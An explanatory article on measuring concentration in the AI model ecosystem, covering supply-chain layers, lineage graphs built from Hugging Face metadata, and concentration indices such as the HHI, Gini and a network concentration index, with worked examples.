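# Measuring concentration in the AI model ecosystem through lineage and dependency networks

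## Models, suppliers and the links between them

Most AI products are the work of many organizations. One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, and a third fills data centres with them and rents out the capacity. A developer trains a model on that capacity, other developers adapt the model, and other companies build it into products. Researchers call this the AI supply chain or, when they focus on models, the model ecosystem. It is concentrated to the extent that a few participants dominate some part of it. To measure this, researchers map which models, products and companies depend on which others, then calculate how evenly use or dependence is spread across them. Both steps can go wrong, and people who disagree about whether AI is centralizing are often examining different parts of the supply chain.

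### One application, followed upstream

Suppose a small company sells veterinary practices an app that turns the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note. The company has no large computers and has never trained a model. When a vet wants a note, the app sends the transcript to a hosting firm through an API (application programming interface), which lets an application send requests to a model that someone else runs. The hosting firm runs a language model on its computers and returns the text. It bills for each request and controls the system. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) expected this to become the main way for organizations to adopt AI, since it takes little money or effort. In supply-chain terms, the hosting firm is upstream of the app, closer to the source of an input, and the vet is downstream, closer to final use.

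The model is upstream of the hosting firm. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A developer made the veterinary model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training its weights further on a much smaller collection of clinical notes. Another method, which takes less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set, an adapter, to work alongside them. Another developer then quantized the veterinary model, storing each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. All of these operations produce a derivative. The base model is the first in the line, with no recorded parent.

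These developers didn't need to know each other, because they found the weights on a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main hub. Only open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can be shared this way. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may send requests and whether anyone may fine-tune the model. An intermediary, a developer that repackages, quantizes or adapts other people's base models for users, may also come between the base model's developer and the app.

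Further up the supply chain, the inputs are physical. The base model's developer trained it in a data centre rented from a cloud provider, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured. Manufacturers of the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuit patterns. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes ASML as a particularly clear chokepoint, a supplier whose loss or refusal to supply would leave many dependents without a ready substitute. Other specialists supply the silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and high-purity gases.

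The line also branches. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a similar app for doctors, in which two unrelated hospitals provide the fine-tuning data. That makes four organizations, not counting the cloud provider or the chip firms. The veterinary company deals with only one of its suppliers and may not know who the others are.

### Nodes, links and loops

The veterinary app and everything it depends on form a directed graph. Each item is a node, and an arrow runs from an input to whatever needs it. Hopkins and colleagues write this as G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows. A pair (u, v) in E means that v was built using u, which makes u a parent of v. A node is an ancestor of v if following arrows from it leads to v, and v is then its descendant. The base model is therefore an ancestor of the veterinary app, although no arrow joins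 them directly.

In a lineage graph, the nodes are models and the arrows run from parent to derivative. If every model in a family has at most one parent, the family forms a tree. Laufer and colleagues show one such tree, in which a single IBM base model has 146 derivatives over five generations. A merged model has two or more parents, so a family that contains one is not a tree. It still has no loops, because a model's parents have to exist before it does.

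Loops appear when a node represents something that persists and changes, such as a company or a continually updated product. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a language model whose users publish articles written with its help. The developer collects those articles from the web and trains the next version on them, and the text may grow more uniform with each round. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a financial example, in which a company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Nothing in such a loop is clearly upstream, so any calculation that assumes a top and a bottom will give odd results.

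A graph whose nodes are assets (datasets, models, applications) can look quite different from one whose nodes are organizations, even when both describe the same facts. The search engine Bing depends on the model GPT-4, so Microsoft depends on OpenAI. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI and sold it computing capacity, but only the graph of organizations can show those links.

The asset graph came first, in March 2023, when Rishi Bommasani and colleagues released *Ecosystem Graphs*, a public catalogue of 262 datasets, models and applications with 356 dependencies between them. A later account, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024), uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to show how an entry works. People post photographs online; the organization LAION gathers them into a dataset; two German university groups and the company Runway train Stable Diffusion on a filtered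 version; the company Stability AI modifies the model and offers it to the public as an image-editing tool. By 2024 the catalogue had grown to 568 assets from 117 organizations, and the UK's competition regulator had used it to review the market instead of building its own database. The catalogue also lacked information on assets that must exist but about which nobody has published anything, such as the data behind GPT-4. Its compilers called these gaps "dark matter".

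Cobbe and colleagues approached the subject through law and accountability, starting from the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. They traced flows of data between organizations and found that the usual unit of analysis, one company and its system, no longer fitted, because a single request might pass through several firms' services and the next might take another route. The same few companies appeared repeatedly in these flows. An application could use a small firm's AI and still run on Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because the small firm rented its infrastructure from one of them. OpenAI itself ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud at the time, but Cen and colleagues, whose dataset covers organizations and runs to October 2026, record it serving its models through Google's cloud as well.

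### Three meanings of concentration

People use the word "concentration" for three conditions that often occur together and need not.

The most familiar kind is concentration of use, in which a few actors account for most of the downloads, requests, sales or computing power. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared shares, which is 1 when one actor has everything. Its inverse, the effective number, is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. Suppose ten companies sell veterinary apps and each has a tenth of the market. If the analyst credits use to these companies, the HHI is 0.1 and the effective number is ten. If all ten apps run derivatives of one base model and the analyst instead credits the use to that model's developer, the HHI is 1 and the effective number is one, even though the market is the same.

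Concentration of dependence is about what happens when a supplier fails or refuses to supply, so the availability of substitutes matters more than market share. If the ten companies could switch to another base model within a week, the developer would have little power over them, even though it supplies the whole market. A supplier that accounts for a tiny part of the final bill may matter far more. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the materials and machines behind chips are each such a small part of the finished product's cost that a price rise has little effect downstream, and that the real threat is losing the input altogether. Dependence also tends to be lopsided. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, a large provider needs each of its customers only a little, while a customer may need the provider for its whole business, which gives the provider more power.

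The remaining sense is similarity of behaviour, which computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. All ten veterinary apps might misread the same drug abbreviation because the base model does. That would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would. A shared ancestor can cause this, but so can training on the same web pages, even when the developers have no commercial ties. A shared ancestor also does not guarantee the same behaviour. In one of their studies, Hopkins and colleagues found that developers who fine-tuned a base model could undo a fairness requirement imposed by its original developer, though this had other drawbacks. A lineage graph therefore gives reason to suspect common faults, but only testing the models can confirm them.

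Concentration also varies by layer. Akimitsu measures the layers on one scale and finds an HHI of about 0.115 for the use of leading models, equivalent to about nine equal-sized firms, and 0.141 for cloud platforms, equivalent to about seven. Both are below 0.18, the level above which US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated. The packaging step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip scores 0.81, and leading-edge lithography scores 1.

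These figures are a snapshot and cannot show a trend, but concentration might rise in some layers while falling in others because fine-tuning a model costs much less than training a capable base model. When a good base model becomes available, many organizations that could not have trained one enter the market. Hopkins and colleagues describe how these organizations accept dependence on an upstream supplier in order to enter. Each newcomer makes the application layer more crowded and adds a dependent to the layers above. In the records that Cen and colleagues gathered, the number of organizations grew steadily while relationships, after a dip in 2023, became more unequally distributed among them.

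Chips show a similar pattern. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design AI chips for their own services, so the design layer has more participants than it had when nearly everyone bought from Nvidia. But there is still only one maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Whether AI is becoming more or less centralized therefore depends on the layer, the period and the meaning of concentration, and a claim about it should specify all three.

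### What depends on the answer

Competition authorities care about concentration because a firm that controls an input can set the terms for everyone who needs it, or withhold it from rivals. A high concentration index is a reason to look more closely, but it does not establish abuse. Akimitsu reviews warnings from economists, including Carl Shapiro, that a firm may have a large share because it is better at the job, and that a national or industry-wide figure may not correspond to any market in which customers choose.

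Evidence from other industries raises concerns about resilience. Research on natural disasters cited by Akimitsu found that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers suffered large losses, and that the damage was concentrated where the input was specific and hard to replace. Software has a milder form of this problem. When a provider updates or withdraws a model, applications built on it can stop working properly for reasons their developers can neither see nor reverse.

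Concentrated inputs also create political power. A state with jurisdiction over a central supplier can cut off supply to its adversaries or, where information flows through the supplier, monitor them. A company in the same position gains the means and a motive to influence the rules that apply to it.

Supply chains also make safety rules harder to apply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes firms not sharing what they know about risks, often for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and risks that arise only when components from different firms are combined. Information that firms do share may become less accurate as it passes along the chain. Hopkins and colleagues considered a chain of models in which each firm must explain its system's decisions but relies on explanations from the firm upstream. They proved that the error in the final explanation can grow exponentially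 with the length of the chain. The last company in the chain may therefore be unable to comply with a rule that puts the whole duty on it.

Bommasani and colleagues compare the AI ecosystem with the car industry, where US regulators can trace which cars contain a faulty batch of brakes and order a recall. Regulators have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. If someone found that a widely used training dataset had been tampered with, no comparable body could identify which models and products had inherited the problem, or tell their users. Such a body would need at least a dependency map.

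The map would also show where a single measure reaches furthest. Concentration in a layer is hard to judge because it creates both a danger and a means of control. One failure or self-interested decision there spreads to everything below it, but a rule or check applied there can also take effect downstream. Conditions on a handful of chip suppliers are easier to enforce than conditions on everyone who uploads an adapter. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues' argument that computing power is unusually governable, partly because so few firms produce it, but also notes that the narrowest layers lie largely in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of antitrust law. Even where a government has jurisdiction, its agencies may disagree, since a competition authority would like more suppliers in such a layer and a safety regulator has an easier job with few.

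## Choosing what to count and which index to use

Two analysts can use the same download records, make no arithmetic mistakes and still report very different levels of concentration. An index summarizes a list of shares, and that list depends on the analyst's earlier choices of question, unit, boundary, link, weight, attribution rule and period.

In a hypothetical market with 100 downloads, firm X has released an open-weight base model and an intermediary has uploaded quantized copies of it. The copies get 50 downloads and X's own page gets 10. Firms Y and Z, which trained their own base models, get 20 each. Depending on what the analyst wants to know, downloads can be credited to the uploader, which gives four participants with the intermediary as the largest, or to the developer of the base model, which gives three participants with X as the largest.

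### From the question to the shares

The question should come first because it determines most of the other choices. Someone worried that an attacker might take over a hub account and tamper with its files should look at uploaders, since a hijacked intermediary would expose half of all downloads. Someone worried about a flaw in X's weights should count everything descended from them, which comes to 60 downloads. An official who wants to know what an export ban would stop should probably look at chips instead.

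The unit is whatever holds a share, which can be a model, a developer, a corporate group or a country. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, calculated concentration separately for models, developers and countries. Cen and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of an organization, so an analyst may treat Google DeepMind as a separate developer, as part of Google or as part of Alphabet. They group all of these under Google, but someone studying rivalry between research labs might want to count them separately.

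Combining units always raises the HHI. If two actors have shares a and b, treating them as one replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that US competition agencies issued in 2023, gives this formula for the effect of a merger. So if each developer belongs to one country, the HHI by country can't be lower than the HHI by developer for the same data. For example, Akimitsu's HHI for frontier models, the most capable ones, is about 0.049 by developer and 0.554 by country, equivalent to about 20 equal developers but fewer than two equal countries. A start-up choosing a supplier would care about concentration by developer, while a government worried about sanctions would care about concentration by country.

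Some participants don't fit the chosen unit. To protect privacy, Longpre and colleagues didn't assign countries to individual account holders, so their ranking of countries lists "unaffiliated user" and "international/online" alongside the United States and China. Suppose a category like this has 40% of downloads. Counting it as one country adds 0.16 to the HHI. It should add much less if the people behind it are scattered across the world, and more if they all live in the country that already leads.

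The boundary determines which models are counted. Hugging Face hosts text generators alongside models that only sort text into categories or help people search it, and someone who needs a chatbot can't use those instead. If the question is about language models and firm Z's model generates images, Z's 20 downloads are excluded. X's share, including the intermediary's copies, then rises from 60% to 75%, even though the number of downloads for each model hasn't changed.

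Measured concentration in ordinary markets also depends on where economists draw the boundaries. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Both can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town, because the chain's national share grows and the town gains a competitor. Benkard and colleagues, whom Akimitsu also cites, used narrow market definitions like those in antitrust cases and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019. Akimitsu's rule is to draw the boundary where substitution becomes hard.

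For a network, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a link. The annotators who traced model families for Longpre and colleagues recorded one model as derived from another only if it had inherited the other's weights, not just its architecture or code. By that rule, a model trained only on another model's answers has no parent, even if it has picked up many of the same faults. Links between companies are more varied. Cen and colleagues sort them into types such as investment, provision and regulation, and include proposed deals as well as established ones. One proposed deal is ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, which depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell them in China. A link like this shows what ByteDance planned to use, which may differ from what it ended up using.

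The weight is the quantity the analyst divides into shares, such as downloads, requests, revenue or computing power. A hosting firm might download a model once and use it to answer a million requests, while a hobbyist might download it and never run it. Longpre and colleagues treat downloads as a proxy for adoption that shows trends better than precise levels of concentration. In Akimitsu's figures, the same layer scores 0.049 by developer and 0.115 by usage.

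The attribution rule credits a derivative's use either to its uploader or to the developer of its base model. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid. They call crediting the base model "recursive" attribution, because the credit passes up from derivative to parent, through as many generations as necessary. In the example, crediting the uploaders gives the intermediary a share of 0.5, X 0.1, and Y and Z 0.2 each:

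HHI = 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.34

The effective number is 1 / 0.34, or about 2.9. Crediting the base developers moves the intermediary's 50 downloads to X:

HHI = 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

The effective number falls to about 2.3. The HHI rises by 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, the same amount that a merger between X and the intermediary would add. If X, Y and Z all use the same chip supplier, the HHI of the chip layer is 1 under either rule.

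Crediting base developers doesn't always raise the HHI. If the intermediary's 50 downloads had been of models from 50 other developers, one each, the same switch would have lowered the HHI from 0.34 to about 0.10. The effect depends on whether intermediaries specialize in one developer's models or repackage models from many. Merged models need an additional rule because they may descend from several developers' base models. Splitting the credit between the parents keeps the shares adding up to 1, while giving each parent full credit counts the same download more than once.

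The measurement period matters because leaders change. Suppose one developer gets every download in one year and a rival gets every download in the next. The HHI is 1 in each year but 0.5 for the two years combined if their totals are equal, so two successive monopolies look like a market with two equal competitors. Old models can also remain in the records, so for much of their analysis Longpre and colleagues count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

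### Four ways to summarize the shares

The largest actor's share is s₁, the next largest is s₂, and so on down to sₙ, where n is the number of actors. The shares add up to 1.

The top-k share is the total held by the k largest actors:

Cₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

In the example, the two largest uploaders have 70% of downloads, and the two largest base developers have 80%. This top-2 share is easy to explain and doesn't require good data on small actors, but it doesn't show how the leaders divide their total. Two actors with 46% each have the same top-2 share as one with 90% and another with 2%.

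The HHI does distinguish between those cases:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is the probability that two downloads picked at random, allowing the same one to be picked twice, went to the same actor. Its minimum is 1/n, when all n actors have equal shares. Because each share is squared, large shares count for much more than small ones. An actor with half the market contributes 0.25, and one with 1% contributes 0.0001.

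The US agencies' threshold of 0.18 lies between the HHI of five equal firms (0.20) and that of six (0.167). The Department of Justice presumes that a merger will harm competition if it adds more than 0.01 to the HHI and leaves the market above 0.18, though the firms can rebut this. The agencies raised their thresholds in 2010 and went back to the original ones in 2023. *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a memo from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to its staff, kept the 2023 guidelines in effect. The threshold is therefore partly a matter of policy, and it is meant for screening mergers between firms that sell things. It is a handy reference point for free downloads on a model hub, but there is no particular reason to think that something changes there at 0.18.

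The effective number is the same information on a more intuitive scale:

N = 1 / HHI

Akimitsu traces the interpretation of the effective number as a count of equal-sized actors to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969, and political scientists use the same formula to count the effective parties in a parliament. In the example, one actor with half of the downloads and three much smaller ones give an effective number of 2.9, so that value doesn't mean there are about three serious competitors.

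The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every actor with every other:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all i and j) / 2n

The vertical bars mean the absolute difference between two shares, and the sum counts each pair twice. G is 0 when all actors have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many actors has everything. It is also 0 when there is only one actor, so reporting only the Gini for the chip layer in the example would make a monopoly look perfectly equal.

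### When the indices disagree

Longpre and colleagues use the HHI and the Gini together because the HHI emphasizes the leaders, while the Gini weights all participants equally. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose two developers have 50 downloads each, so the HHI is 0.50 and the Gini is 0. If eight newcomers then take one download each, leaving the original two with 46 each, the HHI falls to 0.42 because both large shares have shrunk. The Gini rises to 0.72 because downloads are now spread unevenly across ten developers.

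In the Gini calculation, only pairs of one large and one small developer have a gap. There are 16 such pairs, each with a gap of 0.45. Counting each pair twice gives 14.4, and dividing by 2n = 20 gives 0.72. Inequality has risen sharply because most participants are now tiny, even though users have more choice than before.

| Downloads per actor | Top-2 share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
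| 50, 20, 20, 10 (credited to uploaders) | 70% | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| 60, 20, 20 (credited to base developers) | 80% | 0.44 | 2.3 | 0.27 |
| 50, 50 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 46, 46 and eight at 1 | 92% | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 90, 2 and eight at 1 | 92% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Similarly, in the market with the intermediary, crediting base developers raises the HHI but slightly lowers the Gini, because the intermediary drops off the list. If the analyst keeps the intermediary on the list with zero downloads, the Gini is 0.45 instead of 0.27, while the HHI stays at 0.44. The Gini depends heavily on who is on the list, and records of AI models and companies contain a great many actors whose share is close to zero.

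In the part of Cen and colleagues' data that concerns AI models, the Gini is 0.873 and the HHI is 0.036, equivalent to 27.6 equal actors. Both values are compatible with a few dozen prominent organizations and a long tail of others that rarely appear. Read alone, the Gini could suggest a near-monopoly and the HHI healthy competition.

Decisions about cleaning the data therefore affect the two indices differently. Cen and colleagues leave out actors that appear in fewer than three rows of their dataset, a sensible precaution against errors by the language model that extracted the relationships. Dropping small actors usually changes the HHI very little, but it can change the Gini a lot. In the market with eight newcomers, dropping every actor with fewer than two downloads would leave only the two original, equal actors and return the Gini to 0. Ginis from two studies are comparable only if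 both studies treat small actors the same way.

Kvålseth (2026), in *The new rank-based concentration index*, objects that the HHI lacks "value validity", roughly the property that values on the scale fairly represent degrees of concentration. Suppose one developer has half of all downloads and 50 others have 1% each. The HHI is 0.255, although a reader might reasonably place such a market around the middle of the scale. Kvålseth's alternative divides each share by its rank before adding them up (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + s₃/3 and so on), which gives about 0.54. This may well be a better scale for describing a single market, but HHI values are easier to compare because competition authorities and most studies of AI concentration already use the index.

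### Adding the links between actors

None of these indices changes if the largest actors also supply one another. Riso and Zoia (2026), in *Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks*, propose a Network Concentration Index (NCI) that does. Centrality measures such as PageRank give each node a score for its position in a network, while the NCI gives one figure for the network as a whole:

NCI = wᵀAw / (1 − HHI)

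Here w is the list of shares and A is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked actors and a 0 for every other pair. The numerator, wᵀAw, is the product of the two shares in each linked pair, summed over all linked pairs and doubled. The denominator is what the numerator would be if every actor were linked to every other. The NCI is therefore the probability that two randomly chosen downloads went to linked actors, given that they went to different actors.

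Suppose X, Y and Z have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that 1 − HHI is 0.56. If the only link is that Y rents computing capacity from X, the numerator is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 and the NCI is 0.24 / 0.56, or 0.43. If the only link is between Y and Z, the numerator is 0.08 and the NCI is 0.14. The shares and the HHI are the same in both cases.

Riso and Zoia did the same with ten nodes whose shares ran from 30% down to 2%, giving an HHI of 0.176. They arranged about the same number of links in different ways. The NCI was 0.514 when the four largest nodes all had links to one another, 0.095 when the links were mainly among small nodes, and 0.287 when they placed the links at random.

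Riso and Zoia prove that if links form at random, the expected NCI equals the density of the network, the fraction of possible links that exist. Density is therefore the benchmark for judging an NCI. With one link out of a possible three among X, Y and Z, it is 0.33. An NCI of 0.43 means that the link joins larger actors than expected by chance, and 0.14 means that it joins smaller ones.

They then applied the index to economic data:

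- In a production network of 56 industries in 2014, with each industry weighted by its share of the value added in the world economy, the NCI was 0.078 and the HHI 0.032.
- In a trade network of 44 countries plus a "rest of the world" category, the NCI was 0.265 and the HHI 0.113.
- In a network of 20 of the largest US listed companies, weighted by market value and linked by how closely their share prices moved together, the NCI was 0.194 and the HHI 0.088.

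Riso and Zoia emphasize that the NCI was more than twice the HHI each time, and conclude that links between large actors amplify concentration. By their own proof, though, the HHI is the wrong comparison. A dense network will have a high NCI however its links are arranged, so the ratio to the HHI can't by itself establish amplification in production or trade. The evidence for amplification is stronger in the share-price network. The method they used there always keeps 19 of the 190 possible links among 20 companies, so the density is 0.10 and the NCI is nearly twice the value expected by chance.

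In the share-price network, the NCI rose from about 0.10 in mid-2015, the chance level, to between 0.16 and 0.21 by 2017–2020. Riso and Zoia weighted companies by their end-of-2024 market values throughout, so the rise shows that the companies that were largest at the end of 2024 had become more central. The 2015 figure therefore doesn't measure how concentrated the market was by 2015 values.

The other two results depend on a cut-off for what counts as a link. In the trade network, two countries have a link if the flow of goods and services between them, relative to their output and averaged over both directions, is above 0.005. With a cut-off of 0.0005 the NCI is above 0.9, and with one beyond about 0.015 it is close to zero. Riso and Zoia chose 0.005 because it falls in the range where the trade network's hubs are visible. That is reasonable, but the NCI of 0.265 has little meaning without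 the cut-off. One of the three hubs is the "rest of the world", which is a large trading partner partly because it combines so many countries.

Applying the NCI to AI would bring further difficulties. Its links have no direction, so the index is the same whether a start-up can't operate without its cloud provider or the provider can't operate without the start-up. The result can also depend on what the analyst counts as a link. If X, Y and Z share a chip supplier but have no dealings with one another, the NCI is 0 when only direct dealings count and 1 when a shared supplier also counts. In a layer with only one supplier, such as the most advanced lithography machines, 1 − HHI is zero and the NCI is undefined.

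### What the shares leave out

A high index doesn't establish market power, which is the ability to raise prices or impose terms without losing much business, and market power can change while the index stays the same. Suppose a supply chain has a monopoly in each of two layers. Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that because each monopolist adds its own markup, the chain produces less and charges more than a single firm that owns both layers. If the two monopolists merge, final prices may therefore fall, while the HHI of each layer stays at 1. A merger between layers can also do harm without affecting either index, for example if a cloud provider buys a developer and then denies capacity to the developer's rivals.

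Shares also don't measure how easily customers could switch. X's 60% might come from users who could replace its model by changing a line of code, or from hospitals that would have to repeat a year of safety testing first.

The HHI also leaves out potential entrants. A firm with a capable but unreleased model may keep existing developers from charging more, but its share is zero, so it adds nothing to the index. Including such firms raises the Gini coefficient, which wrongly suggests more concentration. Two developers with 50 downloads each have a Gini of 0. Adding eight firms that are ready to enter raises it to 0.80, even though customers now have more alternatives.

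## Building a family tree of models from a hub's records

To credit a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, an analyst has to know what that base model is. For open-weight models, most of this information comes from what uploaders enter on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues built a lineage graph from a mid-2025 copy of those entries. The hub has grown a great deal since then. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on inferring lineage from weights, reports 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, so the 1.86 million in the 2025 dataset would be a little over half of that total.

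### From model pages to a graph

Each model on Hugging Face has metadata, a short structured record of its name, creation date, downloads, task and tags. Most also have a longer description called a model card. Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata first. Hugging Face's API returns lists of at most 1,000 models, so they requested one list after another until they had covered the whole site. They then requested the model cards one model at a time. An analyst who only wants the tree can skip the cards and use about 500 megabytes of metadata instead of the full dataset of about 10 gigabytes.

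The tags identify a model's parent. A tag beginning with `base_model:finetune:` ends with the name of the model that the uploader fine-tuned, and similar tags mark adapters, quantized copies and merges. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders enter the parent's name in a field called `base_model`, or a list of names for a merge. The site then infers which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader specifies it.

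Despite its name, the field is for a model's immediate parent, which may itself be a derivative. The documentation's example of a parent is Zephyr, a fine-tune of a model from the French company Mistral. If an uploader takes the field's name literally and enters the original ancestor, the record omits the generations in between. The field is also optional and unverified, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out, and most models have no recorded parent.

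Building the graph from these tags takes four steps:

1. Create a node for each model and draw an arrow to it from every parent that its tags name. Label the arrow as a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge.
2. Find the roots, which are the models with no incoming arrow.
3. Count the steps from the root to each model to get its generation.
4. Ignore the direction of the arrows and group all the models that some path connects. Each group is a family (a weakly connected component, in the language of network science).

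A merged model complicates the third step because the model may be one generation from one root and four from another. The analyst then has to choose between the shortest path, the longest path and the path through a particular parent.

Two other groups built similar graphs in 2025. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, started with 1.3 million models and removed every one that had neither a parent nor a child, which left about 400,000. They also inspected the 800 largest families by hand and filled in missing entries. Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, searched web pages and model cards for links that the metadata lacked, including phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their graph contains 334,020 of the roughly 1.8 million models then on the site:

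| Type of model | Number in the graph |
|---|---|
| Base models | 28,384 |
| Fine-tunes | 115,211 |
| Adapters | 79,254 |
| Quantized copies | 98,143 |
| Merges | 13,028 |

It also has nodes for 68,634 datasets, which the other two graphs leave out.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) builds a more recent graph from 2,556,240 records from February 2026, combining several metadata fields. Its arrows run from derivative to parent, the reverse of the usual direction. Anyone who combines it with an older dataset has to flip one set of arrows, or the base models in one dataset will look like descendants.

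### Bursts and chains

In the finished graph, for example, IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 derivatives all descend from those two. IBM therefore has 18 derivatives if only direct children are counted and 146 if all descendants are. The larger count is more sensitive to missing records. If the uploader of either of those two fine-tunes had left the parent field empty, that model and all its descendants would have become a separate family.

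Families of the same size can have very different shapes. One base model may have 146 direct copies, or each model may be the parent of the next in a long line. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a measure that distinguishes these cases. They were studying how posts spread on Twitter, but the measure works for any tree. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of nodes:

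ν = (sum of dᵢⱼ over all i and j) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of nodes and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between nodes i and j, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In a pure burst, each copy is one step from the source and two steps from every other copy, so the average distance is just under 2 however large the burst is. In a single chain, the average is (n + 1)/3, which grows with the chain's length. A family of 147 models would average 1.99 steps as a burst and 49.3 as a chain.

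Depth, the number of generations, is simpler but easily misleads. A single long branch makes a family deep even if nearly all the family's models are direct copies of the root. Averaging the depth of all the models fixes this, but the average is also high for a long chain that ends in a large burst. Structural virality stays low for such a chain, since most pairs of models are both in the burst and only two steps apart. It can still mislead, because a family made of two bursts joined by a long chain scores high although little of it grew generation by generation.

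On Twitter, Goel and colleagues found that structural virality was usually low even for very popular posts, because most of the sharing came from one large broadcast. Laufer and colleagues report in their appendix that many Hugging Face families also have low structural virality and consist mainly of bursts. There is still considerable branching, and some models are nearly 40 generations from their root. To calculate structural virality, they turned each family into a tree by keeping only the first-listed parent of each merge.

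Very long chains may not involve many developers. Rahman and colleagues traced one model, command-r-1-layer, back through 39 levels of fine-tuning. Another, clinical_260k, is 19 levels below clinical_180K, and the names suggest that someone saved the same model at regular intervals during training and uploaded each version. Horwitz and colleagues call this pattern a "snake". They contrast it with a "fan", which one person can also produce by training many variants of one parent with different settings.

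Most derivatives are close to their root. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. In a tree, each chain of a given length ends at a different model, so counting only fine-tuning links, about 21% of fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. Language models have deeper families than vision models. In a sample of more than 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models were one step from the root, compared with 55% of language models. Quantized copies make families larger but rarely deeper, since 99.41% of them have no recorded children.

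### What changes between parent and child

A lineage graph also shows whether information that developers attach to a model stays the same when others adapt it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and their derivatives in 320,065 recorded inheritances and found that about 48,000 (14.98%) differed. They then ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes between them, and 84% of those changes went in the same direction along the ranking. If the changes had been random, no ranking would have fitted much more than half.

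The licence for Google's Gemma models comes first in that ordering. It requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, such as generating pornography. When the licence changes, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without those conditions. Some derivatives of models with a non-commercial licence also carry the MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell copies.

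It is less clear how many of these changes break the parent's terms. In their preprint, Laufer and colleagues wrote that the changes depart from those terms "at times", but in the abstract of the conference version they wrote "often in violation". The 15% figure doesn't measure violations, because it includes changes that the parent's licence allows, such as a developer putting stricter terms on a derivative of an MIT-licensed model. Uploaders can also choose the wrong licence from the menu. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) looks for specific conflicts, such as a permissive licence on a derivative whose parent requires derivatives to keep the same terms. It treats even these as "potential risk indicators" and not as proven violations, which seems the safer reading.

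Licence conditions can also be lost when models are built into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by using a permissive licence. A base model developer's conditions may therefore be missing from the licence by the time the model reaches users.

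Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. When both parent and derivative have a model card, the derivative's is about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only among fine-tunes and adapters, and they suspect that the software used to make such models generates the cards.

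Part of the difference in length probably arises because the average counts each parent once per child, so a famous base model with a long card and 5,000 children is counted 5,000 times. The average still describes the typical link in the graph, but it doesn't show that documentation keeps halving with each generation. The licence figure is weighted the same way, so the habits of people who adapt a few popular models strongly affect the 15%.

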